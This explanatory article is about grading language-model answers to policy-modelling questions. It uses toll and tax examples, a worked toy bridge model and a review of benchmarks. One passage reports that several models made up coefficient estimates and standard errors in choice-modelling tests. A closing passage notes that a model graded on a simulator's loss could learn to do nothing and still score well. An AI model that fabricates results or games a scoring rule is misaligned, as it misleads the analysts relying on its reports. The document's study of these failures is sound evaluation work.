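# Grading language models on policy-modelling questions: how to score answers that are fluent but methodologically weak

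## Policy-modelling questions and what a sound answer contains

A policy-modelling question is about the probable effects of a policy, and its answer depends on a quantitative model of how people and systems respond. Typical examples are how much a new property tax would raise and whether a higher minimum wage would reduce employment. Government departments, consultants and academics have worked on such questions for decades, mostly with purpose-built models. Researchers now also put them to AI language models and have to judge the replies. This is hard because the replies usually read well, even though many leave out something that would change the result.

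Suppose a city planner asks how a 4-dollar toll on a congested bridge would affect traffic, revenue and different kinds of traveller. Two competent analysts would produce different reports. One may have a detailed model of the road network and the other a spreadsheet, and they will probably borrow different estimates of how strongly drivers react to price. A grader therefore has no single correct text to check a reply against, and no observed figures until the city starts charging. Some methods are still better than others. Multiplying today's traffic by 4 dollars is a worse method than one that accounts for drivers who would stop using the bridge, however well the reply is written.

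In 2011 Seattle's SR 520 bridge began to carry a toll of up to $3.50 each way, varying by time of day, while the parallel Interstate 90 stayed free (Peirce, Puckett and colleagues, 2013). Traffic on SR 520 fell by 34 per cent, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Traffic volumes declined by 34 percent on SR 520* (2018). A revenue forecast based on the old traffic count would have been about 50 per cent too high. Even a forecaster who predicted the drop correctly could have wrongly assumed that all those trips would disappear. According to an early count in Sightline's *SR-520* (2012), Interstate 90 gained about 15,400 cars a day and the road around the north end of the lake about 3,400. The tolled bridge had lost roughly 33,000, so more than half of the missing trips had only moved to other roads.

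### The parts of a sound answer

An answer must first define its outcome and its baseline. The outcome might be cars per day on the bridge or across the whole lake, and in Seattle those two measures gave very different results. The baseline is what would happen without the policy, not what happens today. In the Department for Transport's *TAG Unit M1.1 Principles of Modelling and Forecasting* (2024), the UK government's guidance for transport modellers, analysts compare two forecasts for the same future year that differ only in the scheme. A before-and-after comparison does not isolate the policy's effect in this way. Public transport ridership on SR 520 rose by 38 per cent after tolling began, but the region was also investing in public transport at the time, so an analyst cannot attribute all of the increase to the toll.

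Budget analysts work the same way. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for the US Congress, measures each bill against a baseline, a ten-year projection of current law. CBO (2025) gives the example of a bill to limit annual increases in the cost of the food basket that sets food-assistance benefits. CBO expects the government's scheduled reviews in 2027 and 2032 to raise that cost, and it includes those increases in its baseline. If the reviews turn out differently, the same bill will save a different amount.

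The answer should next state its assumptions, so that a reader can dispute them. For a transport forecast, the Department for Transport lists the number of potential users and their behaviour, the infrastructure, the cost and time of travel, and trends such as fuel prices. The toll answer would have to state, for instance, whether lorries pay the same as cars and whether the free bridge has room for more traffic. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the UK's official fiscal forecaster, sets out its assumptions for a new charge on expensive homes in its *Supplementary forecast information high value council tax surcharge costing*. It takes its own house-price forecast, adds growth of 0.4 to 0.6 per cent a year for new building, and estimates that 165,000 properties would be liable in 2028-29 before anyone reacts to the charge.

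People do react, and a behavioural response is whatever they do differently because of the policy. Drivers facing a toll can change route, destination, time of day or mode of travel, or stay at home. In the ordering that the Department for Transport describes as common, route choice is the most sensitive to cost and the decision whether to travel at all is the least. Modellers usually express the strength of a response as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity divided by the percentage change in another that causes it:

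elasticity = (% change in trips) / (% change in cost)

With an elasticity of −0.3, a 10 per cent rise in cost removes 3 per cent of trips. A brand-new toll has no earlier price to take a percentage of, so the calculation needs a broader notion of cost. Transport modellers use generalised cost, which in its simplest form is

generalised cost = money paid + (value of time × travel time)

where the value of time is the money a traveller would pay to save a given amount of travel time, say 20 dollars for an hour. Fuller versions add waiting, crowding and discomfort.

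The best-documented tax example is the 50 per cent rate that the UK introduced in April 2010 on incomes above £150,000. With no change in behaviour, some 300,000 people would have owed an extra £7.5 billion a year. The government forecast only £2.6 billion, because it expected to lose the other £4.9 billion as people worked less, retired, left the country or arranged their affairs differently. OBR's *The additional rate of income tax*, published with the 2012 Budget, explains the difference between the two figures. Under the old 40 per cent rate a high earner kept 60p of an extra pound, and under the new one 50p, a fall of about a sixth. The government assumed a taxable income elasticity of 0.35, so it expected taxable income to fall by just under 6 per cent. Even a fall of that size removes much of the extra revenue, because the government loses the 40p it used to collect on each pound of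 income that disappears and gains only 10p on each pound that remains.

Averages like these hide heterogeneity, the differences between people that make one policy affect them differently. The Department for Transport tells modellers to separate at least business trips, commuting and other travel, and notes that income affects both the ability and the willingness to pay tolls. These segments often value time differently. If a 4-dollar toll saves a driver ten minutes, the driver benefits only if they value their time at more than 24 dollars an hour. NBER's *Evaluating Urban Transportation Policies* summarises research on Beijing, which found that charging drivers by distance hurts poorer households more unless the city returns the revenue suitably, in which case they can end up better off. When the researchers removed differences in preferences from their model, its estimates of the overall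 gain changed substantially.

In tax work the split is often by income band. *Direct effects of illustrative tax changes bulletin (June 2025)* (2025), from HMRC, the UK tax authority, puts a one-penny change in the basic rate at £6.9 billion for 2026-27. A one-penny rise in the top rate brings in £145 million, and a one-penny cut costs £175 million. No single figure for the "effect of a penny on income tax" could replace these estimates. The OBR considers high earners more willing and able than most taxpayers to rearrange their work and finances.

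Feedback is the easiest part to leave out of a fluent answer. If the toll takes cars off the bridge, traffic there speeds up and some drivers return, so the first estimate of the fall in traffic is too large. Modellers therefore look for an equilibrium, where traffic and travel times are consistent and no driver would gain by switching. One part of the model turns travel costs into trips, another assigns the trips to roads and works out new travel costs, and the loop runs until successive rounds barely differ. The Department for Transport warns that failing to get close enough to equilibrium can produce "highly misleading appraisal results". In the Beijing work, too, the welfare findings were sensitive to whether congestion could adjust inside the model. That model also let households relocate. This strengthened the congestion charge, because people moved closer to work, and weakened subway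 expansion, because they spread out.

Professionals differ on whether to include feedback from the whole economy. In *Dynamic scoring of policy measures in OBR forecasts*, the OBR assumes that a tax cut worth 1 per cent of GDP raises GDP by about a third of a per cent in the first year, with the effect fading to nothing by year five, and it feeds the extra income back into its revenue forecast. CBO's cost estimates include ordinary behavioural responses, such as how many people will claim a benefit, but by long-standing convention they generally leave out changes in total output (Gullo, *Dynamic Analysis at the U.S. Congressional Budget Office*). Elmendorf, Hubbard and Williams (2024) note that CBO and the Joint Committee on Taxation have become better at estimating these wider effects, but mostly publish them apart from the official figures. A grader should not mark down an answer for following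 either convention, but may mark it down for not revealing which one it follows.

Two kinds of computer model, agent-based simulation and microsimulation, come up repeatedly in this work. An agent-based simulation contains many individual people or firms, each following rules of behaviour, and their interactions produce the overall result. Microsimulation also models individuals, but the word has two meanings. In traffic engineering, it means simulating single vehicles, second by second or finer, and the Department for Transport counts it as an agent-based method. In tax analysis, it usually means applying the tax and benefit rules to each household in a large sample and adding up the results, often with no interaction between households.

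Traffic microsimulations contain deliberate randomness, so analysts run them many times, and the spread of results is one source of uncertainty. The inputs and behavioural parameters contribute more. In *Traffic Analysis Toolbox Volume III*, the US federal guidelines on traffic microsimulation, Wunderlich, Vasudevan and colleagues (2019) urge analysts to test a range of conditions, including bad weather and accidents, instead of one "average" day. The toll answer might likewise report results for a weak and a strong response by drivers. The 50 per cent rate shows how much this can matter. By 2012 the evidence favoured an elasticity of 0.45 over 0.35, and the estimated yield, now measured as the cost of returning to 40 per cent, dropped to £0.6 billion. A single figure is still legitimate if the reader knows what it represents. CBO deliberately gives Congress point estimates, aimed at the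 middle of the likely outcomes.

The last requirement is that the conclusion be no stronger than the analysis supports. A simulation of the morning peak on the bridge supports a claim about morning queues, but not about annual revenue, let alone fairness. The UK's Office for Statistics Regulation made a similar point about tax in November 2025, after hearing concerns that HMRC's published estimates were unclear about behaviour. In its *Review of compliance with the Code of Practice for Statistics* (2025), it asked HMRC to describe its models and their accuracy, suggested guidance on what the figures can be used for, and questioned whether modelled figures should be labelled "official statistics" at all.

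### Standards older than language models

None of these requirements is new. The US federal guidelines date from 2004, and the National Academies' *Practices for Operational Traffic Simulation Models* (2025) lists their seven steps: scoping, data collection, building a base model, checking it for errors, comparing it with field observations, analysing the alternatives and reporting. The British transport guidance expands a 2014 text. Both strongly emphasise documentation. Wunderlich and colleagues ask for a running document of methods and assumptions, and the Department for Transport asks for a log of uncertainties and a statement of which impacts the chosen methods may miss.

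The British text requires detail to be proportionate, so a modeller may simplify wherever more detail would not add materially to the analysis. A grader therefore has to ask whether a missing piece would have changed the result before counting its omission as a fault. The 2004 edition of the American guidelines contained criteria such as "to the analyst's satisfaction", which led to disputes that graders may recognise, because satisfaction varies from one analyst to the next. The 2019 update set out to replace all such criteria with statistical tests against observed data.

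Practice varies more than the guidance documents do. When the National Academies surveyed US state transport departments, all 49 that replied used traffic simulation. To calibrate their models, 19 relied mainly on their own state's guidance and 10 on one of the two editions of the federal guidance, while 15 decided project by project. Only 20 had a process for recording departures from guidance. Experts recruited from these agencies will not all judge a language model's answer by the same standard, which is one reason to write the standard down as a rubric.

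### Three ways to fail

A wrong number is an error within an otherwise adequate method. The forecast for the 50 per cent rate included behavioural responses but used an elasticity that later evidence showed to be too low. Correcting such an error means changing the value and rerunning the calculation.

A methodological omission is a missing assumption, group, response or feedback that would change the answer's numbers or its conclusion. The same tax forecast also contained an omission. High earners had a year's warning of the new rate and brought forward at least £16 billion of income to pay 40 per cent on it, at a one-off cost to the government of about £1 billion. The original costing made no allowance for this. A better elasticity would not have fixed the problem, because the calculation had no term for income moved from one year to another.

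An unused caveat is harder to catch. The answer mentions a relevant factor, then calculates as if it did not exist. For example, a reply about the bridge might warn that some drivers will divert to the free crossing, then two paragraphs later multiply the full present traffic by 4 dollars. A grader who only checks for the word "diversion" will give credit for it. Graders can test for this error by deleting the caveat and seeing whether any figure or conclusion would have to change.

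Some caveats of this kind are acceptable. CeMPA's *Policy impact assessment*, a microsimulation of a UK budget's effects on households, acknowledges that the measures change incentives to work and might change how much people work, but leaves those changes out. That is proper for an estimate of the direct effect on incomes. The omission would be a fault only if someone used the estimate to draw conclusions about employment.

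Modellers have worried about omissions by language models in particular. *Large Language Models for Agent-Based Modelling* (2025) warns that the systems may propose mechanisms that sound plausible but lack empirical support, and may miss subtle feedbacks. The warning is based on discussions among the paper's authors rather than a measured error rate, and it concerns the systems of 2024 and early 2025. The models of late 2026 are far stronger than those in most published comparisons on specialist questions, so the rankings in those comparisons are out of date. Their grading methods are still worth studying, because a stronger model can also leave out the free bridge.

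## How an omitted assumption changes the answer: a bridge toll worked through

An invented crossing makes the city planner's question about a 4-dollar toll small enough to solve by hand. Suppose 15,000 people cross a river each morning, by car over a bridge or by rail. Rail takes 40 minutes however many people use it. The bridge slows down as it fills:

bridge time = 20 + 2q minutes

where q is the number of cars in thousands, with one person in each. Driving and rail cost the same money, so before the toll people care only about time. In equilibrium nobody gains by switching, so the two journeys must take equally long:

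20 + 2q = 40, so q = 10

Without a toll, 10,000 people drive, 5,000 take the train, and each trip takes 40 minutes. The city then charges each car 4 dollars. The four versions below differ only in their assumptions about the travellers and the trains.

### Four answers to one question

In version (a), the toll changes nobody's behaviour, so the same 10,000 people drive and the city collects 10,000 × 4 = 40,000 dollars a morning. The bridge still takes 40 minutes, so each driver pays 4 dollars and saves no time. This is hard to believe, because any of them could take an equally quick train and keep the money.

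Version (b) lets people respond and gives all of them the average value of time, 20 dollars an hour. At that value the toll is equivalent to

4 / 20 × 60 = 12 minutes

of extra travel. People switch to rail until driving, with those 12 minutes included, is no worse than the train:

20 + 2q + 12 = 40, so q = 4

Now 4,000 people drive, the city collects 16,000 dollars, and crossing the bridge takes 28 minutes. Each driver saves 12 minutes, which is worth exactly the 4 dollars they pay, and rail passengers travel as before. No traveller is better or worse off until the city spends the revenue.

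An analyst who let people respond to the toll only once, based on the old bridge time of 40 minutes, would compare 52 minutes by bridge (40 plus 12 for the toll) with 40 by rail and conclude that nobody would drive. But an empty bridge takes only 20 minutes, or 32 with the toll, so people would start driving again.

Version (c) keeps the average and drops the assumption that everyone is average. Now 5,000 travellers value their time at 36 dollars an hour and 10,000 at 12 dollars. The mean is still 20:

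(5 × 36 + 10 × 12) / 15 = 20

For the high-value group the toll is equivalent to 4 / 36 × 60 = 6.7 minutes, and for the low-value group to 4 / 12 × 60 = 20 minutes. With the toll included, even an empty bridge would take a low-value traveller the equivalent of 20 + 20 = 40 minutes, the same as rail, so once there are other cars they all take the train. If all 5,000 high-value travellers drive, the bridge takes 20 + 2 × 5 = 30 minutes, or 36.7 with the toll included. That is still less than the train's 40 minutes, so none of them would gain by switching. The city collects 20,000 dollars. Each high-value traveller saves 10 minutes, worth 6 dollars, and pays 4, for a gain of 2 dollars. Low-value travellers still spend 40 minutes, so they neither gain nor lose.

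Version (d) has the same two groups, but the trains also become crowded. Rail now takes 35 minutes plus 1 minute for every thousand passengers. Without a toll,

20 + 2q = 35 + (15 − q), so 3q = 30 and q = 10

which is the old starting point, with 10,000 cars and 40 minutes by either route. Counts and journey times collected before the toll would therefore fit versions (c) and (d) equally well. With the toll, 5,000 people again drive and the bridge takes 30 minutes, but 10,000 people are on the trains, which take 35 + 10 = 45 minutes. A low-value traveller who went back to the car would face 30 + 20 = 50 minutes, so they all stay on the train. Cars and revenue are the same as in (c). Each low-value traveller, however, loses 5 minutes, worth 12 × 5 / 60 = 1 dollar.

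| Version | Cars | Revenue | Bridge and rail times | Change per traveller, before revenue is spent | All travellers together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) No response | 10,000 | $40,000 | 40 and 40 min | Drivers −$4, rail passengers 0 | −$40,000 |
| (b) One average value of time | 4,000 | $16,000 | 28 and 40 min | 0 | 0 |
| (c) Two groups | 5,000 | $20,000 | 30 and 40 min | High-value +$2, low-value 0 | +$10,000 |
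| (d) Two groups, crowded trains | 5,000 | $20,000 | 30 and 45 min | High-value +$2, low-value −$1 | 0 |

### What a check of the revenue misses

A competent writer or a language model could turn any row of this table into a clear memo with a formula and a recommendation. If (d) describes the real city, a grader who knows that the toll will raise 20,000 dollars can reject the memo based on (a), where the figure is twice as high, and the one based on (b), where it is a fifth too low. The same grader would pass the memo based on (c), because its traffic, revenue and bridge time are all correct. But a planner who read that memo would conclude that nobody loses, when in fact two-thirds of travellers do.

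The grader has to look at the results for each group and at what the answer assumes about the trains, because checking only the total effect on travellers would miss the error. That total is zero in both (b) and (d), so the memo that treats everyone as average gets it right even though it is wrong about every individual.

Whether the crowded trains count as a methodological omission also depends on the question. If the planner wanted only a revenue forecast for a 4-dollar toll, they would make no difference, and a grader should not deduct marks for leaving them out. At 2 dollars they would. The toll is then equivalent to 10 minutes for a low-value traveller. With uncrowded trains, 5,000 people still drive and the city collects 10,000 dollars. With crowded ones, some low-value travellers return to the bridge until

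20 + 2q + 10 = 35 + (15 − q), so q = 6.7

and revenue is about 13,300 dollars. A grader therefore cannot label an omission harmless in general. It has to be harmless for the policy and the outcome in the question.

### Road pricing and public transport in Chicago

*Optimal Urban Transportation Policy* (Almagro, Barbieri and colleagues, 2024), a working paper last revised in July 2026, does this kind of calculation for Chicago. It combines public transport, taxi and ride-hailing data with mobile-phone locations from January 2020, and counts the remaining motorised trips as car trips. Travellers in the model can also walk, cycle or stay at home. At peak hours, the value of time runs from $8 an hour in the poorest fifth of the population to $57 in the richest. On a congested road, 10 per cent more traffic makes a car journey take about 2 per cent longer.

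If a road charge is the only policy available, the best rate is 38 cents a kilometre, which almost doubles the cost of driving. The weekly changes, in millions of dollars, add up as follows:

−34.27 (travellers) + 34.01 (city finances) + 1.40 (taxi and ride-hailing profits) + 2.53 (less environmental damage) = 3.67

The charge raises overall welfare by $3.67 million a week, but travellers would still be $0.26 million worse off if the city returned all the revenue. That loss is a small difference between two large estimates, each with a wide margin of error, so it is safer to say that travellers would roughly break even. An answer that reported only the overall gain would omit that most of it comes from lower pollution and carbon emissions rather than better journeys.

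Adding public transport to the policy changes the result for travellers, which an analyst who held bus and train services fixed would miss. The city would then charge 36 cents a kilometre, make buses and trains virtually free, and run buses 32 per cent and trains 40 per cent more often. Overall welfare rises by $6.56 million a week, about one and a half times what the road charge and a transit reform within the existing budget would achieve separately. Travellers lose $10.88 million before any refund, but the city has $15.15 million left to return, enough to put them $4.27 million ahead.

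The answer to "who loses most?" depends on how loss is measured. Before refunds, middle-income travellers lose the most dollars per trip from the road charge because they rely most on cars, but the poor lose the largest percentage of the benefit they get from travelling. A flat refund to every resident would leave the poorest fifth better off. Two answers could name different losers and both be right if each states its measure.

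Extra detail improves some policies much more than others. When Almagro and colleagues let the road charge vary by time of day and between the centre and the rest of the city, the weekly gain rose only from $3.67 million to $3.75 million. When they let bus frequency vary with how busy each route was, the gain from transit reform within the existing budget rose from $0.60 million to $3.27 million. An answer that proposes a single road charge for all times and areas therefore misses almost none of the available gain, but one that changes frequency by the same percentage on every bus route misses most of it.

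The Chicago model also has omissions. It holds people's homes and destinations fixed, but the paper cites studies of how much relocation matters. Allowing for relocation reduced the welfare effects of road pricing by around 20 per cent in London and increased them by 18 per cent in Beijing and 10 per cent in New York. Graders could reward the paper for citing these figures, because they let a reader judge whether the omission threatens the conclusion.

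### Differences between travellers in other studies

The Beijing research behind the NBER summary contains a close parallel to versions (c) and (d). In *Efficiency and Equity Impacts of Urban Transportation Policies with Equilibrium Sorting*, Barwick, Li and colleagues (2021) compared driving restrictions with a per-kilometre charge that cut congestion by the same amount. The restrictions reduced welfare, while the charge raised it when the revenue was returned. A grader who looked only at congestion would have scored the two policies equally. Omitting household moves, differences in preferences or the response of congestion also changed how the policies ranked. In the final version of the study, omitting unmeasured differences in taste turned the charge's welfare gain into a loss.

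Other differences between drivers also matter, perhaps more than value of time. In *Value Pricing or Lexus Lanes?*, Cook and Li (2024) studied Interstate 405 in Washington State, where toll lanes run beside free ones and the price changes every five minutes. Most drivers there had a similar value of time, between about $17 and $23 an hour. Compared with making every lane free, the tolls cost morning drivers $29,100 a day and raised $37,600. With that revenue returned, all four income groups gained, and the poorest quarter gained most, about $5,000 a day. Version (c) might instead suggest that tolls favour richer drivers, who usually put a higher price on their time.

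Some drivers gained more than others mainly because of geography. Lower-income drivers tended to travel further along the highway, and the toll rose more slowly with distance than the time saved did. An answer that divided drivers only by value of time would have included heterogeneity but missed this effect. Uncertainty also mattered. Cook and Li attribute $6,900 of the $8,500 net daily gain to drivers being able to see the traffic before deciding whether to pay. A model in which everyone knows their travel time in advance cannot include this benefit.

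*Comparing Congestion Pricing Strategies with Evidence from a Large-Scale Simulation Framework* (Mori, de Souza and colleagues, 2024) uses an agent-based simulation of Austin, Texas, to compare a flat charge per mile with a charge based on the delay on each road. Both raised about $4 million a day, so a revenue check would not distinguish them. But the delay-based charge cut the hours lost to congestion by 36 per cent, and the flat charge cut them by 13 per cent. Residents of central Austin paid most under the delay-based charge, while people in the outer areas paid most under the flat charge. These are simulated results for 2035, so they show what the model implies, not what drivers did.

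### What the toy model leaves out

Everyone in the invented city travels at the same time of day. Real drivers can leave earlier or later, which can change the case for a toll. Hall's *Pareto Improvements from Lexus Lanes* shows that a toll on some lanes of a highway can leave every driver better off even before anyone spends the revenue. Heavy traffic reduces the number of cars a road can carry, so a toll that varies through the rush hour and spreads out departures lets more cars through. *Can Tolling Help Everyone?*, a 2020 Cato Institute paper, models drivers who differ in value of time, preferred arrival time and flexibility. It estimates that pricing every lane adds $2,400 per road user a year to welfare but costs some users $2,390, while pricing half the lanes makes some people better off and nobody worse off.

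Changes of departure time can also weaken a toll. Tarduno (2022), in *For Whom the Bridge Tolls*, studied drivers in the San Francisco Bay Area after bridge tolls rose in 2010 and the busiest bridge introduced a higher peak price. In the simplest case, with one kind of tolled trip and one kind of untolled trip, the best toll is

toll = damage per tolled trip − (share of deterred trips that reappear untolled × damage per untolled trip)

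where damage means the delay and pollution that a trip imposes on others. If a tolled trip does 3.50 dollars of damage, and 30 per cent of deterred drivers switch to an untolled hour in which each does 2 dollars of damage, the best toll is 3.50 − 0.3 × 2 = 2.90 dollars. For a peak-hour charge to enter central San Francisco, Tarduno puts the best price at $2 to $3, below the $3 to $4 of damage per trip. Such a charge would achieve about a third of the gains of an ideal scheme that priced every trip separately.

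The evidence is mixed. Cook and Li found little movement out of the peak on Interstate 405, and in the Austin simulation the delay-based charge moved evening trips towards the peak, probably because lighter traffic let people travel when they wanted to. The design of the charge probably explains part of the difference, since a toll that ends at a fixed hour gives drivers a reason to wait that a flat all-day charge doesn't. A grader should be stricter about answers that omit departure times when the question concerns a peak-only toll.

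The toy model also fixes the number of trips at 15,000. In Chicago, the road charge on its own removes 2.49 million car trips a week, but public transport gains only 0.55 million. Total motorised trips fall by 1.81 million because people walk, cycle or do not travel. A model in which every former driver takes the train would greatly overstate crowding there. Demand forecasts for toll roads can also be badly wrong. Sydney's Cross City Tunnel attracted around 30,000 vehicles a day when its planners had expected 90,000, as Mori and colleagues note, though an error in the total number of trips is only one possible cause.

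Finally, the toy model leaves out how the city spends the money. If the city in version (d) divided its 20,000 dollars equally among the 15,000 travellers, each would receive 1.33 dollars. Low-value travellers would then be 33 cents better off instead of 1 dollar worse off, and high-value travellers would be 3.33 dollars better off. If the city spent the money on extra trains instead, the 45-minute rail journey might become shorter, and we would have to redo the calculation with the new rail time.

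## Choosing questions and answer keys

The invented bridge has exact answers because its description includes every assumption. Real policy questions don't come with a complete list of assumptions, so test writers must also choose an answer key, the reference graders use to check a reply. It can be a known solution, a simulation's output or an observed outcome. Each kind of key checks only some parts of a policy-modelling answer, so the choice of questions limits what any score can show.

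### Exam questions with fixed answers

University courses are an obvious source of questions with known solutions. *Benchmarking the Capabilities of Large Language Models in Transportation System Engineering* (Syed, Light and colleagues, 2024) presents TransportBench, a set of 140 problems from two courses at the University of Illinois. Seventy-three are true-or-false statements, and the rest need a worked answer. Human experts marked the replies of seven models. The most accurate, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 72.6 per cent on the true-or-false statements and 71.6 per cent on the other problems.

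Those models are obsolete, but the two scores still show why the format of a question matters. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest from m options. Then

expected accuracy = k + (1 − k) / m

Allowing for random guesses, a score of 72.6 per cent on questions with two options means the model knew about 45 per cent of the answers. With four options, the same score would mean it knew about 63 per cent. Guessing hardly helps with a worked answer, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably better at the worked problems than at the true-or-false ones, even though its scores were almost equal.

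*TRIP-Evaluate* (Gong, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is a newer and larger set of 837 four-option questions on transport rules, engineering and traffic scenes, including 194 on planning and design. Every wrong option contains one identifiable error, such as a missing condition. The longest option can normally be at most 1.25 times as long as the shortest, so that length does not give the answer away. Gong and colleagues also label each question by skill and difficulty, so they can report separate scores for, say, calculation and recall. They judge that models are approaching practical usability on text questions but still find substantial weaknesses in multi-step engineering calculations.

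Wrong options of this kind can catch some methodological omissions. A question about the invented toll could offer revenues of 40,000 dollars (nobody responds), 16,000 (everyone has the average value of time) and 20,000 (there are two groups of travellers), and a wrong choice would show which mistake the model had made. But for only one option to be right, the question has to state that there are two groups and give their values of time. It therefore can't test whether the model would account for the two groups without being told, as a real planner would need it to.

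A proposed test called *TransportationBench* would have models carry out practical tasks, such as safety audits, as well as answer knowledge questions. Its first stage would have 75 questions and scenarios on road safety, written with certified professionals. Simple questions would be scored automatically and complex ones with AI assistance, and human experts would check both. The proposal was an outside entry to an ideas competition run by ARPA-I, the infrastructure research agency of the US Department of Transportation. The department published it, but it does not represent federal policy on testing.

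### Calculations checked by a rules engine

Tax and benefit rules allow harder questions that still have exact answers, because software can apply the rules to any household. In *TaxCalcBench*, Bock, Molisee and colleagues (2025) gave four models complete data for 51 invented US taxpayers and asked for each finished federal return. The answer key came from human experts and the tax engine of the researchers' company, Column Tax.

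The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got every checked line right on 32 per cent of returns. The same output scored 52 per cent when the researchers allowed an error of up to 5 dollars per line, and 81 per cent when they counted single lines instead of whole returns. Many of the small errors came from applying the percentage rates at incomes where taxpayers have to use a printed table. For a head of household with a taxable income of 26,000 dollars, Claude Opus 4 calculated a tax of 2,789 dollars, but the table gives 2,792. The strict rule makes sense for a tax return, but a policy forecast can be out by a tenth of a per cent without misleading anyone, so its graders need a tolerance based on how large an error would change the decision.

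These scores date from July 2025, and newer models have replaced all four. A test from DAPLab, a research lab at Columbia University, is closer to a policy question in one respect, because it withholds some of the facts. The model can get them only by asking a simulated taxpayer, who answers only what it asks. A model that doesn't notice the gap has to invent the missing fact or ignore it. DAPLab tested nine models this way and still describes tax filing as challenging. The same design would work for a toll, with a simulated city official who knows how full the trains are but mentions it only when asked.

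PolicyEngine, a nonprofit, publishes open-source microsimulation models of the US and UK tax and benefit systems and uses them as the answer key for its own test, *PolicyBench*. In the test, a language model reads a description of a household and estimates its taxes, credits and benefits without tools. The US households come from survey-based data, and the 2026 tax rules apply. PolicyEngine warns that its reference outputs are "not administrative truth". If the software contains an error, a language model that applies the law correctly will lose marks.

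*PolicyBench v2* (2026), by the developer MaxGhenis, describes an earlier version of the benchmark that compared models working alone with models that could use PolicyEngine's software. When a model uses the software, the same software produces both the model's figures and the answer key. A high score then shows that the model can enter the household's details correctly and read the result, but not that the result is right.

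Neither TaxCalcBench nor PolicyBench includes behavioural responses. A model could get every household in PolicyBench right and still forecast the revenue from the UK's 50 per cent tax rate as if no high earner would react to it.

### Answers that can be run

Another approach is to ask for a model instead of a number, and then run it. Sfeir, Nova and colleagues (2025), in *Can large language models assist choice modelling?*, asked twelve language models to propose formulas for how people choose between car, bus, air and rail. The type of formula, a multinomial logit, gives each mode a score:

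V = constant for the mode + b(time) × time + b(cost) × cost

probability of choosing a mode = exp(V for that mode) / sum of exp(V) for all available modes

An analyst decides which terms to include, such as income or trip purpose, and a computer finds the coefficients that best match people's choices. Dividing the time coefficient by the cost coefficient gives the value of time. The data contained 1,000 synthetic choices by 500 people and showed each person's gender, income and whether they were travelling on business.

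In two of the five set-ups that Sfeir and colleagues used, the language model had to propose formulas and estimate their coefficients. Only OpenAI's o3, which could run its own code, produced estimates that the researchers could reproduce. The other models estimated their formulas incorrectly or made up the results, including the standard errors. A grader who read only the replies would have seen complete results tables from o3 and the other models alike.

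In the other three set-ups, the language models only proposed formulas and the researchers estimated them. Some estimations did not converge, meaning the search for the best coefficients never settled. For the eight language models in the overall comparison, between 88 and 100 per cent of formulas converged. The researchers left Gemma 3, a smaller Google model, out of that comparison. In one set-up, none of its formulas converged.

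For the formulas that could be estimated, the basic measure of fit is the log-likelihood, which is closer to zero when the formula gives higher probabilities to the choices people made. Extra terms almost always improve it, so analysts also use two measures that penalise complexity, where lower is better:

AIC = 2 × number of coefficients − 2 × log-likelihood

BIC = number of coefficients × ln(number of choices) − 2 × log-likelihood

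Four of the proposed formulas show how much depends on the measure.

| Language model | Log-likelihood | Coefficients | AIC | BIC | Signs of time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −956.7 | 16 | 1,945 | 2,024 | Plausible |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −960.1 | 26 | 1,972 | 2,100 | At least one wrong |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | −967.5 | 14 | 1,963 | 2,032 | Plausible |
| Claude 4 Opus | −972.4 | 8 | 1,961 | 2,000 | Plausible |

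DeepSeek's formula is best on log-likelihood and AIC, and Claude 4 Opus's much simpler one is best on BIC. The Gemini formula has the second-best log-likelihood of the four, but at least one of its time and cost coefficients is positive, which implies people prefer slower or more expensive trips. If the cost coefficient for driving is positive, the formula predicts that a toll will attract drivers to the bridge. Sfeir and colleagues rejected formulas with positive time or cost coefficients, however well they fitted the data.

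Fit was also a poor guide to the value of time. The best-fitting formula that o3 estimated had a log-likelihood of −982 and implied a value of about £12 an hour. Another fitted slightly worse, at −993, and implied about £22. A third fitted much worse, at −1,032, but also implied about £12. A £4 toll equals about 20 minutes of travel at the lower value and 11 minutes at the higher one, so the choice of formula could change a traffic forecast considerably.

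The formulas varied in how much heterogeneity they included. Claude 4 Sonnet used an average of 1.22 socioeconomic variables per formula, while the other seven language models in the comparison averaged between 0.12 and 0.50. DeepSeek V3.2 had the lowest average, but it often let a personal characteristic change the effect of time or cost. It averaged 0.88 of these interactions per formula, more than any other model. A rubric that counted income and gender only as separate terms would have scored it unfairly low.

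Running the simulation an answer proposes is more informative than comparing the answer's wording with a reference answer. *PolicySimEval* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2025) tests policy analysis by agent-based simulation, with 20 full scenarios, 65 narrower tasks and 200 automatically generated ones. The paper tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and reports that the best system achieved 24.5 per cent on the full scenarios. This is a text-similarity score, which measures how many words and phrases a reply shares with an expert's solution, so it doesn't mean that the system solved about five of the 20. Two sound reports based on different models would score poorly against each other. A reply would score very well if it copied the expert's text but changed "most travellers lose" to "most travellers gain".

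PolicySimEval separately measures completed steps and how close the outcomes are to the ideal, and these measures are better suited to policy questions. The paper's interpretation of some other measures is doubtful. It defines one as the error in calibrating agents' behaviour and another as response time, but treats higher values of both as better.

### A simulator's assumptions become the answer key's assumptions

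A simulator can also judge policy choices directly. Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal (2026), in *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting*, connect a small language model to six macroeconomic simulators of a kind that central banks use. At each turn the model sees the state of the economy and chooses a policy instrument and how far to move it, for example a small cut in interest rates. The simulator then works out the next quarter. The score depends on how far inflation, output and similar targets end up from their desired values:

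loss = sum over quarters and targets of weight × (simulated value − desired value)²

The language model may explain its choice, but the explanation earns no marks, so fluent writing cannot improve the score. Dubey and colleagues have not yet reported how well any language model does, but they have published checks of the simulators. The checks that used policies they chose by hand show how sensitive such an answer key can be. In a simulated recession, a small interest-rate cut raised the loss from 216 to 219, and a cut ten times larger raised it to 248. The scoring period was short, and the benefits of a cut, which many economists would expect to help in a recession, take several quarters to arrive. With high inflation and weak output, whether a rate rise lowered the loss depended on its size and on how much weight the researchers gave to inflation.

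A model trained or graded on this score could learn to do nothing and still match the answer key. Dubey and colleagues say that the simulators are "not an oracle for the real economy", and they plan to report results for each simulator separately, including the worst case.

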